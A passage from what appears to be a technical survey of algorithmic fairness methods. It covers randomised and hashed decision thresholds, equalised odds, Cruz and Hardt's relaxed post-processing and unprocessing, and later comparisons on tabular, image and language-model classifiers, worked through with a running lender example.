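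*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) shows that fixed thresholds cause a similar problem when people can improve their scores. Suppose the threshold for a loan is 50 and applicants will work to gain up to 10 points. Someone at 40 makes the effort and gets the loan, while someone at 39.9 doesn't try. Spreading the threshold at random over a range removes this jump in outcomes. If the threshold's probability density never exceeds L, a one-point difference in score changes the chance of a loan by at most L.

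They tested this on 5,000 simulated applicants drawn from the credit-score distributions of black and white Americans. The steepest change in chances between any two applicants fell from 4.4 per unit to 0.1, while the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.986 to 0.975. On law students' records, F1 fell much further, from 0.68 to between 0.55 and 0.59. They assume that people learn which threshold applies to them before deciding how hard to work. The experiments did not enforce equalised odds, although Zuo and Khalili say a small change to the method would allow it.

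### Smooth curves between the thresholds

Small and colleagues replace the flat chance between the two thresholds with a rising curve. Let t₀ and t₁ be the thresholds and p the chance between them. In the simplest version, the chance climbs in a straight line from 0 at t₀ to p at the score

τ = t₀ + (1 − p)(t₁ − t₀)

and then in another straight line from p to 1 at t₁. This keeps the average chance over the range at p, but only if every score counts equally. Real applicants cluster at some scores, so the error rates can change, and the researchers fitted new values of t₀, t₁ and p for each curve.

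For white applicants, the straight-line version runs from 9.5 to 52, with p = 0.348. The table compares the resulting chances with those under the 2016 rule.

| Score | 2016 rule | Straight-line curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0% | 7% |
| 24.5 | 0% | 19% |
| 25 | 50% | 19% |
| 49.5 | 50% | 89% |
| 51 | 100% | 96% |

They also tried quadratic, cubic and fourth-order curves. In every group, accuracy stayed within 0.02 percentage points of the 2016 rule's, and the remaining violation of equalised odds was below 0.0002. Accuracy could not have changed much, because two rules with the same TPR and FPR make the same number of errors, so a smoother rule can only change who bears them. Here, applicants with scores between 50 and 52 are no longer certain to get a loan, and those with scores between 9.5 and 25 gain some chance of one.

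Some of the curves are still very steep. For black applicants, one extra point of score can add 22 percentage points to the chance of a loan under the straight-line version and 42 under the quadratic one. The fourth-order curve limits this to about 9 points, but it rises steadily only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Hispanic applicants, whose ROC curve is the lowest at the shared point, keep a single threshold at 30, where their chance jumps from 0 to 100%. The curves do not achieve equalised individual odds across all four groups, contrary to what Small and colleagues say, because a white applicant can have a 19% chance of a loan while a Hispanic applicant's chance is always 0 or 100%.

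The second test used COMPAS scores for four groups defined by race and sex. Under the 2016 rule, white men with scores from 24 up to 41 all had an 11.6% chance of a high-risk rating, although those at the top of the range were almost twice as likely to reoffend as those at the bottom. The curves removed this flat stretch and changed accuracy by less than 0.03 percentage points in any group.

### The case for lotteries

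Some philosophers and computer scientists think that fairness can require chance. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, start from John Broome's theory of claims. If two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney, giving it to either without a lottery ignores the other's claim. Broome adds that if equal claims deserve equal chances, a slightly weaker claim can hardly deserve no chance at all. A fair allocation therefore has to meet two conditions:

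- People with stronger claims have a greater chance.
- Everyone with some claim has some chance.

A lottery weighted by the strength of each claim meets both conditions. Always choosing the strongest candidates violates the second, and a lottery with equal chances violates the first when claims differ in strength.

If the probability of repayment measures an applicant's claim to a loan, the lender's rule fails this test. Medium-grade applicants in group A have much stronger claims than low-grade ones but the same chance of a loan, and low-grade applicants in group B have some claim but no chance. The argument also assumes that the good is scarce, so it suits kidneys or college places better than loans from a lender with enough money for every creditworthy applicant. It does not obviously apply to a court deciding whom to detain.

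Jain and colleagues also argue for randomising because predictions are less certain than fixed decisions make them appear. In a widely used set of American census data, 95% of people have a combination of recorded features that occurs among both high and low earners. A fixed rule makes the same mistake about such people every time, and the harm grows when many institutions use similar rules. More than 60 of the 100 largest American companies buy hiring software from the same vendor, HireVue, so one tool's mistake could shut a person out of many jobs. Creel and Deborah Hellman had raised this concern in 2022.

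Independent draws reduce this kind of exclusion. Suppose three lenders all use the grades in the main example. If they all accept "medium or above", the same 10 repayers in group A get no loan anywhere. Under the randomised rule, each lender refuses 20 of A's repayers, but only about 9 are refused by all three. However, 73 of A's 100 defaulters get a loan from at least one lender. Applying to several lenders has the same effect as reapplying to one, so whether this is a flaw or a merit depends on how bad it is to lend to someone who defaults. Group B gains nothing, because all three lenders refuse its 20 low-grade repayers.

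### Choosing among rules with the same error rates

The lender can distribute chance differently without moving group A from (0.40, 0.80). For any number k from 0 to about 0.005, it can use these chances of acceptance:

- High: 1 − 27k
- Medium: 1/3 + 103k
- Low: 1/3 − 17k

Compared with k = 0, the lender accepts 20 × 103k = 2,060k more medium-grade repayers and 70 × 27k + 10 × 17k = 2,060k fewer high- or low-grade repayers. For defaulters, the increase and the decrease are both 1,545k, so neither error rate changes.

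| k | High | Medium | Low | Largest step between grades | Applicants who depend on chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 33% | 33% | 67 points | 120 |
| 0.0027 | 93% | 61% | 29% | 32 points | 200 |
| 0.0051 | 86% | 86% | 25% | 62 points | 200 |

The last row is the rule derived from yes-or-no decisions. Above that value of k, medium-grade applicants have a better chance than high-grade ones.

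The middle row has the smallest possible steps between neighbouring grades. Like every k strictly between the two ends, it meets both of Broome's conditions within group A, but the unfairness between A and B remains. About 6 of the 80 high-grade applicants also lose loans that were certain at k = 0. A lender that most wants to spare people a lottery should choose k = 0, and one that most wants better grades to count should choose a value near the middle.

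### Replacing the coin with a hash

Andrew Cotter, Maya Gupta and Harikrishna Narasimhan proposed in 2019 to replace the random draw with a hash function, as Wu and colleagues describe. A hash turns a record into a number that looks random but is always the same for that record. Suppose it gives each applicant a number h from 1 to m. The lender then accepts the applicant if

chance of acceptance ≥ h/m

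With m = 3, a medium-grade applicant in group A gets a loan only if h = 1, which is true of about a third of applicants. High-grade applicants always get a loan. Choosing applicants whose account numbers are divisible by three, as in the earlier example, is a crude version of the same idea.

Once the lender has chosen the hash, the rule involves no chance. The same record always gets the same answer, so reapplying with an unchanged record doesn't help, and an auditor can reproduce every decision.

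A hash works well only if the lender uses the right inputs. If it hashes the grade alone, all medium-grade applicants get the same number, and so do all low-grade ones. Group A then ends up at (0.10, 0.70), (0.25, 0.90), (0.85, 0.80) or (1, 1), and never at (0.40, 0.80). Cotter and colleagues' guarantee is likewise strong only when people are spread over many different inputs. If the lender hashes details such as income, an applicant can change the figure by a dollar and get a new number. A permanent customer number avoids both problems, but an applicant who gets an unlucky number keeps it. If several lenders hashed the same national identity number in the same way, they would all refuse the same people, and the benefit that Jain and colleagues see in independent draws would disappear.

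Hashing still treats people with the same grade differently, and it doesn't make the difference easier to justify. Wu and colleagues proved that hashing can be almost as unfair to similar people as any rule can be. When everyone's chance is close to one half, two nearly identical applicants get different answers about half the time.

They consider drawing one threshold r between 0 and 1 for everybody and accepting each person whose chance of acceptance is at least r. This makes similar people as likely as possible to get the same answer, but it would defeat the lender's purpose, because group A's error rates would equal B's only on average over many draws of r. If r came out at one third or less, the lender would lend to everybody in group A, which would put the group at (1, 1). Otherwise it would lend only to the group's high-grade applicants, which would put the group at (0.10, 0.70).

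As a compromise, Wu and colleagues use a locality-sensitive hash, which tends to give similar people the same number. This keeps overall acceptance rates close to those of the random rule and only modestly loosens the limit on how differently similar people can be treated. However, the hash can treat similar people similarly only to the extent that the random rule already does. Under the 2016 rule, the probability of acceptance jumps at each threshold, so a lender would need to smooth the rule first.

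### Fixed rules that are not thresholds

With a continuous score, the lender can hit both error rates exactly without a coin or a hash. It accepts a band of scores and refuses everyone above or below it. Suppose a group has to reach (0.40, 0.80), which is below its ROC curve but above the diagonal:

1. Start with the band at the top of the scale, wide enough to contain 80% of the repayers. This is an ordinary threshold, so its FPR is on the curve and below 0.40.
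2. Slide the band down, adjusting its width so that it always contains 80% of the repayers.
3. Stop when it contains 40% of the defaulters.

The band must reach that position. At the bottom of the scale, it would contain at least 80% of the defaulters, because the curve is above the diagonal. The FPR changes continuously as the band slides down, so it passes through 0.40.

For example, suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for defaulters and 1.5 for repayers. The lender then has to accept only scores between about 0.25 and 2.81. If half the applicants would repay, it refuses the highest-scoring 5% of applicants, which it could not defend to them because 97% of them would repay.

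The same thing happens with group A's grades if the lender orders applicants arbitrarily within each grade. The band excludes the first 17% of high-grade applicants and includes all the medium-grade ones and 22% of the low-grade ones. These are the shares at k = 0.0065, the far end of the family of equivalent rules.

Aryeh Dvoretzky, Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved a much more general result in 1951. For any finite number of continuous distributions, such as the scores of repayers and defaulters in a group, and any random rule for choosing among a finite number of actions, there is a fixed rule that takes each action with the same probability as the random rule under each distribution. Tang and Zhang's condition for a fixed rule to satisfy equalised odds is therefore easier to meet than it looks when scores are continuous. But the fixed rule may not be sensible. For instance, the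 lender could divide the scores between two thresholds into very narrow strips and accept one strip in three. That would nearly reproduce the coin's error rates, but an applicant whose score rose slightly could lose the loan.

A fixed rule that uses only the score and never favours a lower score over a higher one must be a single threshold, which keeps the group on its ROC curve. If the shared point is off that curve, the lender has to use chance, refuse some people with better scores than others it accepts, or allow a gap between the groups' error rates.

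Chance can also reduce errors when scores are not continuous. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, give an example that amounts to eight applicants, four from each of two groups. In the first group, all four look the same and three would succeed. In the second, two look promising, but only one of them would succeed, and the other two applicants would fail. A fixed rule that accepts the same share of each group has to accept everybody or nobody, and makes four mistakes either way. A random rule can accept each member of the first group with probability one half and only the two promising applicants in the second, which makes three mistakes on average.

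They proved that when the requirement is equal acceptance rates, equal TPRs or equal FPRs, the most accurate rule has to decide by chance for at most one score value in each group. Equalised odds requires both equal TPRs and equal FPRs, and under it the lender always has to decide by chance in at least two of group A's three grades.

### Rules that randomise only between ties

Work from 2025 and 2026 describes optimal rules that decide without chance for most people. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) covers equalised odds within a tolerance, along with limits on other quantities, such as how often a model gives no decision. It proves that an optimal rule always picks the option with the lowest adjusted loss, which includes penalties for the constraints, and uses chance only to choose between tied options.

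To make the rule easier to compute, they soften it. For a yes-or-no decision, it becomes

chance of acceptance = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (adjusted cost of accepting − adjusted cost of refusing)))

A larger β brings the rule closer to a fixed one. If the constraints and costs are known exactly, the softened rule still meets every constraint, and its expected loss is at most (ln 2)/β above the best possible. With β = 100, that is less than one extra mistake per hundred people, and an applicant for whom accepting costs 0.05 less than refusing gets a loan 99.3% of the time.

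Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, found the same structure for decisions with many possible outcomes when the decision-maker does not know anyone's group. Their rule uses the probability that a person belongs to each group, given the other features. They soften the rule in the same way, with a temperature, and lowering the temperature brings the rule closer to a fixed one. If the features vary continuously, exact ties may be rare, in which case the rule makes almost no decisions by chance.

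In the main example, however, accepting and refusing are tied for everyone in group A, so raising β does not make A's rule fixed. With a very small tolerance, raising β leads to the rule in the family with the highest entropy, a standard measure of randomness. That rule accepts about 90% of high-grade applicants, 71% of medium-grade ones and 27% of low-grade ones. This is close to what Small and colleagues wanted, since the chance of acceptance rises smoothly with the probability of repayment, but every applicant in A still faces a lottery.

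## 2023 to 2026: comparisons on real data and the effect of allowing a small gap

The lender in the main example can decide fewer applications by lottery, and eventually none, if it lets the two groups' error rates differ a little. Researchers usually applied the 2016 method to make the rates exactly equal, while most rival methods left a gap. Hundreds of papers nevertheless used the 2016 method as a baseline. Cruz and Hardt worked out how to post-process to any chosen gap, then compared the methods again at the same gap.

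### A separate point for each group

Exact equalised odds puts every group at one shared point on the ROC graph. Cruz and Hardt instead give each group g its own point (F_g, T_g), which must lie in that group's ROC hull. For every pair of groups a and b they require

|F_a − F_b| ≤ r and |T_a − T_b| ≤ r

where r is the tolerance. Within these limits, the lender minimises the same expected cost as before. The FPR and TPR in the cost formula are now averages over the groups, weighted by each group's share of the defaulters and of the repayers.

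The lender reaches its point in each hull by choosing at random among its thresholds. The cost and the limits are linear in the probabilities of these choices, so finding the eight probabilities, four for each group, is a linear program. Cruz and Hardt usually solved it in a few seconds, even on datasets with more than a million people. They released their solution in the Python package error_parity.

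The table gives the lender's best rule at five tolerances. The last column lists the grades for which the lender still draws lots, and the chance of a loan at each grade.

| r | A: (FPR, TPR) | B: (FPR, TPR) | Wrong decisions in 400 | Decided by lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.40, 0.80) | (0.40, 0.80) | 120 | A: medium 33%, low 33% |
| 0.05 | (0.35, 0.85) | (0.40, 0.80) | 110 | A: medium 65%, low 20% |
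| 0.10 | (0.30, 0.90) | (0.40, 0.80) | 100 | A: medium 96%, low 7% |
| 0.13 | (0.25, 0.90) | (0.38, 0.77) | 96 | B: medium 90% |
| 0.15 | (0.25, 0.90) | (0.40, 0.80) | 95 | Nobody |

At first, each extra 0.01 of tolerance prevents two wrong decisions, because the lender accepts one more repayer and one fewer defaulter in group A. The improvement slows once r is about 0.106, where group A reaches the upper boundary of its hull. At 0.15 the lender is back to using "medium or above" in both groups, with no randomness and no fairness correction.

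Just before that, the lottery moves from group A to group B. At r = 0.13 the lender treats A as it would without any fairness requirement, and randomly refuses a tenth of B's medium-grade applicants to keep B's FPR close enough to A's. Exact equalised odds did not change the decisions for group B. A lender that relaxes the requirement should therefore check whom the remaining lottery affects.

In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, randomisation becomes unnecessary at a tolerance of only 0.05, because every group is then on the upper boundary of its hull. A single threshold can reach almost any point on that boundary when the score is finely graded, but the lender has only three grades, so it must still randomise to reach points between the corners. If it could split its grades finely enough to avoid this, it would stop needing randomisation at a tolerance of 0.106 instead of 0.15.

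### Two faults in earlier comparisons

The table also shows how easily comparing methods with different gaps can mislead. Suppose a vendor offers the lender a model trained to be fair, which makes 100 wrong decisions and leaves a gap of 0.10. The lender could get the same result by post-processing its own grades with r = 0.10, so the vendor's model looks better only when compared with exact post-processing, which makes 120 wrong decisions. Cruz and Hardt found such mismatched comparisons throughout the literature and attributed them mainly to software. A simple search solves the exact problem, but the relaxed one is harder to solve, so popular packages left it out.

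The other fault is comparing methods that start from different scores, which makes it impossible to tell a better method from better data. Suppose another vendor's system makes only 70 wrong decisions and has no gap. The vendor may have found a better way to impose fairness, or it may have better data about group B. The lender would also make 70 wrong decisions under equalised odds if its grades for B were as accurate as those for A.

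### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt's remedy is to strip the fairness correction from the rival model and see how accurate its scores are without it. They call this unprocessing, and it works as follows:

1. Take a model trained with some fairness method, and keep its scores.
2. Choose the threshold for each group that gives the fewest errors, ignoring fairness. This is the relaxed problem with no limit on r.
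3. Do the same for every other model in the comparison, so that all of them are now unconstrained.
4. Pick the most accurate one and post-process it to a series of tolerances.
5. Compare the result at each tolerance with the original models that have the same gap.

Suppose the vendor's model makes 100 wrong decisions. If that number falls to 95 after step 2, the model's scores are no better than the lender's grades. If it falls to 80, the model's scores are better, and the lender should buy them and set its own thresholds.

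Unprocessing hardly changes a model that nobody trained for fairness. Ordinary training tends to produce scores that are calibrated in each group, and Cruz and Hardt prove that the cheapest threshold on such scores is the same for everyone:

threshold = cost of accepting a defaulter / (cost of accepting a defaulter + cost of refusing a repayer)

With equal costs this is one half, and at six to one it is 6/7.

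Step 4 assumes that the most accurate scores are also the best ones to correct, which is not always true. In Woodworth and colleagues' example, scores based only on group and scores based only on the credit record both reach 90% accuracy after unprocessing, but only the scores based on the record allow a useful fair rule. Cruz and Hardt wanted to know whether such cases occur in real data.

### The study of 11,000 models

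Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, a large official survey, and one from a survey of medical spending. For each task, they trained 1,000 models, using 20 methods with 50 randomly chosen settings each. Four of the methods were standard ones with no fairness component: gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. The other 16 combined these with two pre-processing and three in-processing techniques. The groups were the four largest racial categories in the data. Cruz and Hardt then repeated the five American Community Survey experiments with only white and Black people, for a total of 11 experiments and 11,000 models.

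They trained each model on 60% of the data, used 20% to choose the most accurate unprocessed model and fit its thresholds, and measured the results on the remaining 20%. They post-processed the chosen model repeatedly, increasing the tolerance in steps of 0.01 up to the gap the model had before correction.

In all 11 settings, post-processing this single model matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within 95% confidence intervals. In-processing methods did best among the others. Pre-processing gave poor trade-offs, and one technique, which learns a new representation of the data, closed the gap only by greatly reducing accuracy. Two of the in-processing methods took ten to a hundred times as long to train as the plain model.

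However, the most accurate scores did not always come from a plain model. The table lists the source of the best scores in the experiments with four groups.

| Task | People | Model with the most accurate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 million | Gradient boosting |
| Health insurance coverage | 1.1 million | Gradient boosting |
| Commuting time | 1.4 million | Gradient boosting on pre-processed data |
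| Employment | 2.3 million | Gradient boosting on pre-processed data |
| Change of address | 0.6 million | Gradient boosting with in-processing |

In three of the five tasks, a fairness method produced the best scores, and Cruz and Hardt undid its fairness effect before applying their own thresholds. One possible reason they give for the better scores is that some of these methods use far more computing time. The study therefore supports setting the gap with thresholds after training, but a developer may still find it worthwhile to try fairness methods to get better scores.

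The 11 settings also differ in difficulty. With only two groups, the most accurate model already had a gap below 0.1 in four of the five census tasks, and below 0.01 in two of them. Almost any method would do well there. The income task with four groups was much harder, with an initial gap of 0.38.

The study covers only tabular data about people and only methods with ready-to-use code. Gradient boosting performs very well on such data, so its scores are probably close to Bayes-optimal, the condition under which theory favours post-processing. The medical survey, with 49,075 people, gave much wider confidence intervals than the census data. Cruz and Hardt warn that scores learned from so few people may be further from optimal, and ask for more research on when the result fails to hold.

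### Later tests on tables of data

Several later comparisons agree with Cruz and Hardt. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) computed the best trade-offs that threshold rules can reach and compared them with those of an in-processing algorithm. The threshold rules' trade-offs were clearly better. The in-processing algorithm had no access to group membership, yet its decisions resembled those made with a separate threshold for each group. This comparison measured differences in acceptance rates, so it supports Cruz and Hardt's explanation more than their result about equalised odds.

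*Where to Intervene?* (2026) trained models on synthetic records, generated with added noise to limit what anyone can learn about a real individual. Post-processing reduced the differences between groups more than pre-processing or in-processing did. The 2016 method behaved consistently whether the privacy protection was strong or weak. Pleiss and colleagues' calibrated version was the least predictable of the three post-processing methods tested.

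Other results are less favourable, though some come from weak data. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) compared three post-processing methods on several measures, including the equalised-odds gap, and found none consistently best. One of its datasets is German Credit, grouped by gender. Cruz and Hardt had rejected this dataset because it contains only 1,000 records, from 1973 to 1975, and coding problems make it impossible to recover a person's sex.

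*ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, included Cruz and Hardt's package. The package did very well when evaluated on yes-or-no decisions, but much worse on the scores behind them. The lender's example shows why. Exact equalised odds gives group A's medium-grade and low-grade applicants the same chance of a loan, so ranking the group's applicants by that chance gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.80, compared with 0.87 for the original grades. An organisation that needs fair rankings or probabilities, not just fair decisions, may do better with a method designed to produce them.

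### Several criteria at once

Jiang and Dobriban extended the search for points inside the hulls to other fairness criteria. They wanted acceptance rates, TPRs, FPRs and positive predictive values (PPVs) each to be nearly equal across groups. These criteria conflict when base rates differ, so each one has a tolerance.

The PPV is a ratio of rates, which does not fit into a linear program. Jiang and Dobriban get round this by choosing a central value q and requiring every group's PPV to be within half the tolerance δ of it. For a group with base rate p, the lower limit then becomes

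pT ≥ (q − δ/2) × (pT + (1 − p)F)

which is linear in F and T once q is fixed. They solve one linear program for each q on a grid and keep the cheapest solution. To reach the chosen point in each group, they mix a threshold rule with a coin toss that ignores the score, much as Fairlearn does.

They tested the method on COMPAS data with two groups and on the census income task with five groups. The scores came from a small neural network, and the results are averages over 50 random splits of the data. The table compares these results with those of a method by Xian and Zhao that aims only at equalised odds. The tolerance was 0.05.

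| Data and correction | Accuracy | TPR gap | FPR gap | PPV gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, none | 68% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| COMPAS, equalised odds only | 67% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| COMPAS, all four criteria | 61% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Income, none | 79% | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Income, equalised odds only | 78% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Income, all four criteria | 69% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

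Coming close to equalised odds lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on both datasets, but it widened the PPV gap, as expected from Chouldechova's identity. Adding the other criteria lowered accuracy by a further six to nine points. Little of that loss is due to the method, since even an "oracle" that chose the best rule using the test outcomes, which no real lender could know, reached 62% on COMPAS and 69% on income. The average PPV gap of 0.07 is still above the tolerance, but Jiang and Dobriban count it as a success because it is within two standard deviations of 0.05.

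They also report that their method changes few decisions, about 6% on COMPAS and 3% on income. These figures count only the changes made by the final random step, after the thresholds have moved. On the income data, accuracy fell by ten percentage points, so at least 10% of decisions must differ from the original model's.

In a further test on the income data, Jiang and Dobriban limited the gaps in TPR, in PPV and in the share of refused people who would have succeeded, each to 0.10. Accuracy fell from 78% to 57%. They did not limit the gap in FPR this time, and it grew from 0.09 to 0.57, so satisfying more criteria can leave a model much further from equalised odds than before.

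### Whole curves and adjustable trade-offs

A lender that changes its costs, and so its preferred threshold, has to solve the linear program again. Vummintala and colleagues designed FROC to avoid this by bringing two groups' entire ROC curves within a tolerance ε of each other, so that the groups' rates will be close whatever threshold the lender picks later.

FROC changes only the upper curve. The method draws a diamond around each of a series of points on the lower curve, containing every point within ε, and moves the matching point of the upper curve to the diamond's edge. Where the upper curve passes through the diamond, the new point is on the upper curve. Otherwise it is either directly above the lower curve's point or directly to its left, whichever loses less area under the curve. Vummintala and colleagues proved that this loses as little area as possible, provided that the curves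 do not cross and meet some conditions on shape and spacing.

FROC's tolerance limits the sum of the two gaps, so it is stricter than Cruz and Hardt's limit on the larger gap. With ε = 0.05, group A could move from (0.40, 0.80) to either (0.40, 0.85) or (0.35, 0.80). Either way, the lender would make 115 wrong decisions, compared with 110 under r = 0.05.

On census data, FROC brought men's and women's curves to within 0.05 of each other and reduced accuracy by less than 0.1%. This was an easy test, since the curves were at most 0.08 apart to begin with. Across all the experiments, accuracy fell by at most 2%. FROC sometimes outperformed other methods at small tolerances, and Vummintala and colleagues suggest that those methods may have closed the gap further than required. If so, the comparison has the fault that Cruz and Hardt described, because it matches the methods by the gap requested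 instead of the gap achieved.

Sakata and Fukuchi also adjust fairness after training, but they train the model to prepare for that adjustment. Their method shapes the features so that the people whose decisions will change have scores close to the fairest threshold. They measured the area that each method's trade-offs cover on a graph of accuracy against fairness, where a larger area is better. The area rose from 0.73 with ordinary post-processing to 0.82 with their method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and from 0.79 to 0.80 on census data. They tested only demographic parity and left equalised odds to future work. Their approach is compatible with Cruz and Hardt's advice, because it improves the scores and then sets the gap with thresholds.

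*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* estimates the lowest error attainable at each size of gap, which helps a developer comparing such methods see how much improvement is still possible. The estimate uses only each case's probability of the positive outcome and the person's group, and it covers demographic parity and equal opportunity. Since equalised odds includes equal opportunity, its lowest error can never be below the equal-opportunity curve, but it may be much higher. In the lender example, equalised odds leads to 120 wrong decisions and equal opportunity to 97.5. The estimate also depends on the probabilities, which for census data came from a logistic regression, so a better model might achieve a lower error than the estimated minimum.

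### Images and language models

There is less evidence on data other than tables, and it is more mixed. In a medical imaging benchmark by Zong and colleagues, the leading in-processing methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training, according to *OxonFair* (2024). Large image models can fit their training cases almost perfectly, so their error rates on those cases are close to zero in every group and a fairness constraint has little to correct. OxonFair, a software toolkit, therefore enforces fairness on separate validation data. But the fact that in-processing failed does not by itself show that post-processing would succeed.

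Sakata and Fukuchi's results on photographs give some evidence the other way. On CelebA and on UTKFace, another set of face images, at least one in-processing method covered a larger area than ordinary post-processing. On UTKFace, the best in-processing method covered an area of 0.89, compared with 0.82 for ordinary post-processing. However, the in-processing methods also produced more poor results at some settings. The fairness criterion was again demographic parity.

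The most direct disagreement with Cruz and Hardt comes from a study of text classifiers. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) tested prompt changes, in-processing and post-processing on classifiers built from language models. In-processing gave better trade-offs between fairness and performance than post-processing. One would have to unprocess the trained classifiers to find out whether the advantage came from better scores or from the fairness constraint itself. According to the paper, a classifier that reads text also rarely has the group labels that most post-processing methods need.

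Developers who rent a closed language model from another company usually cannot retrain it as they wish, so in-processing is often not an option. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) therefore uses post-processing to build fair classifiers on top of closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o in its experiments.
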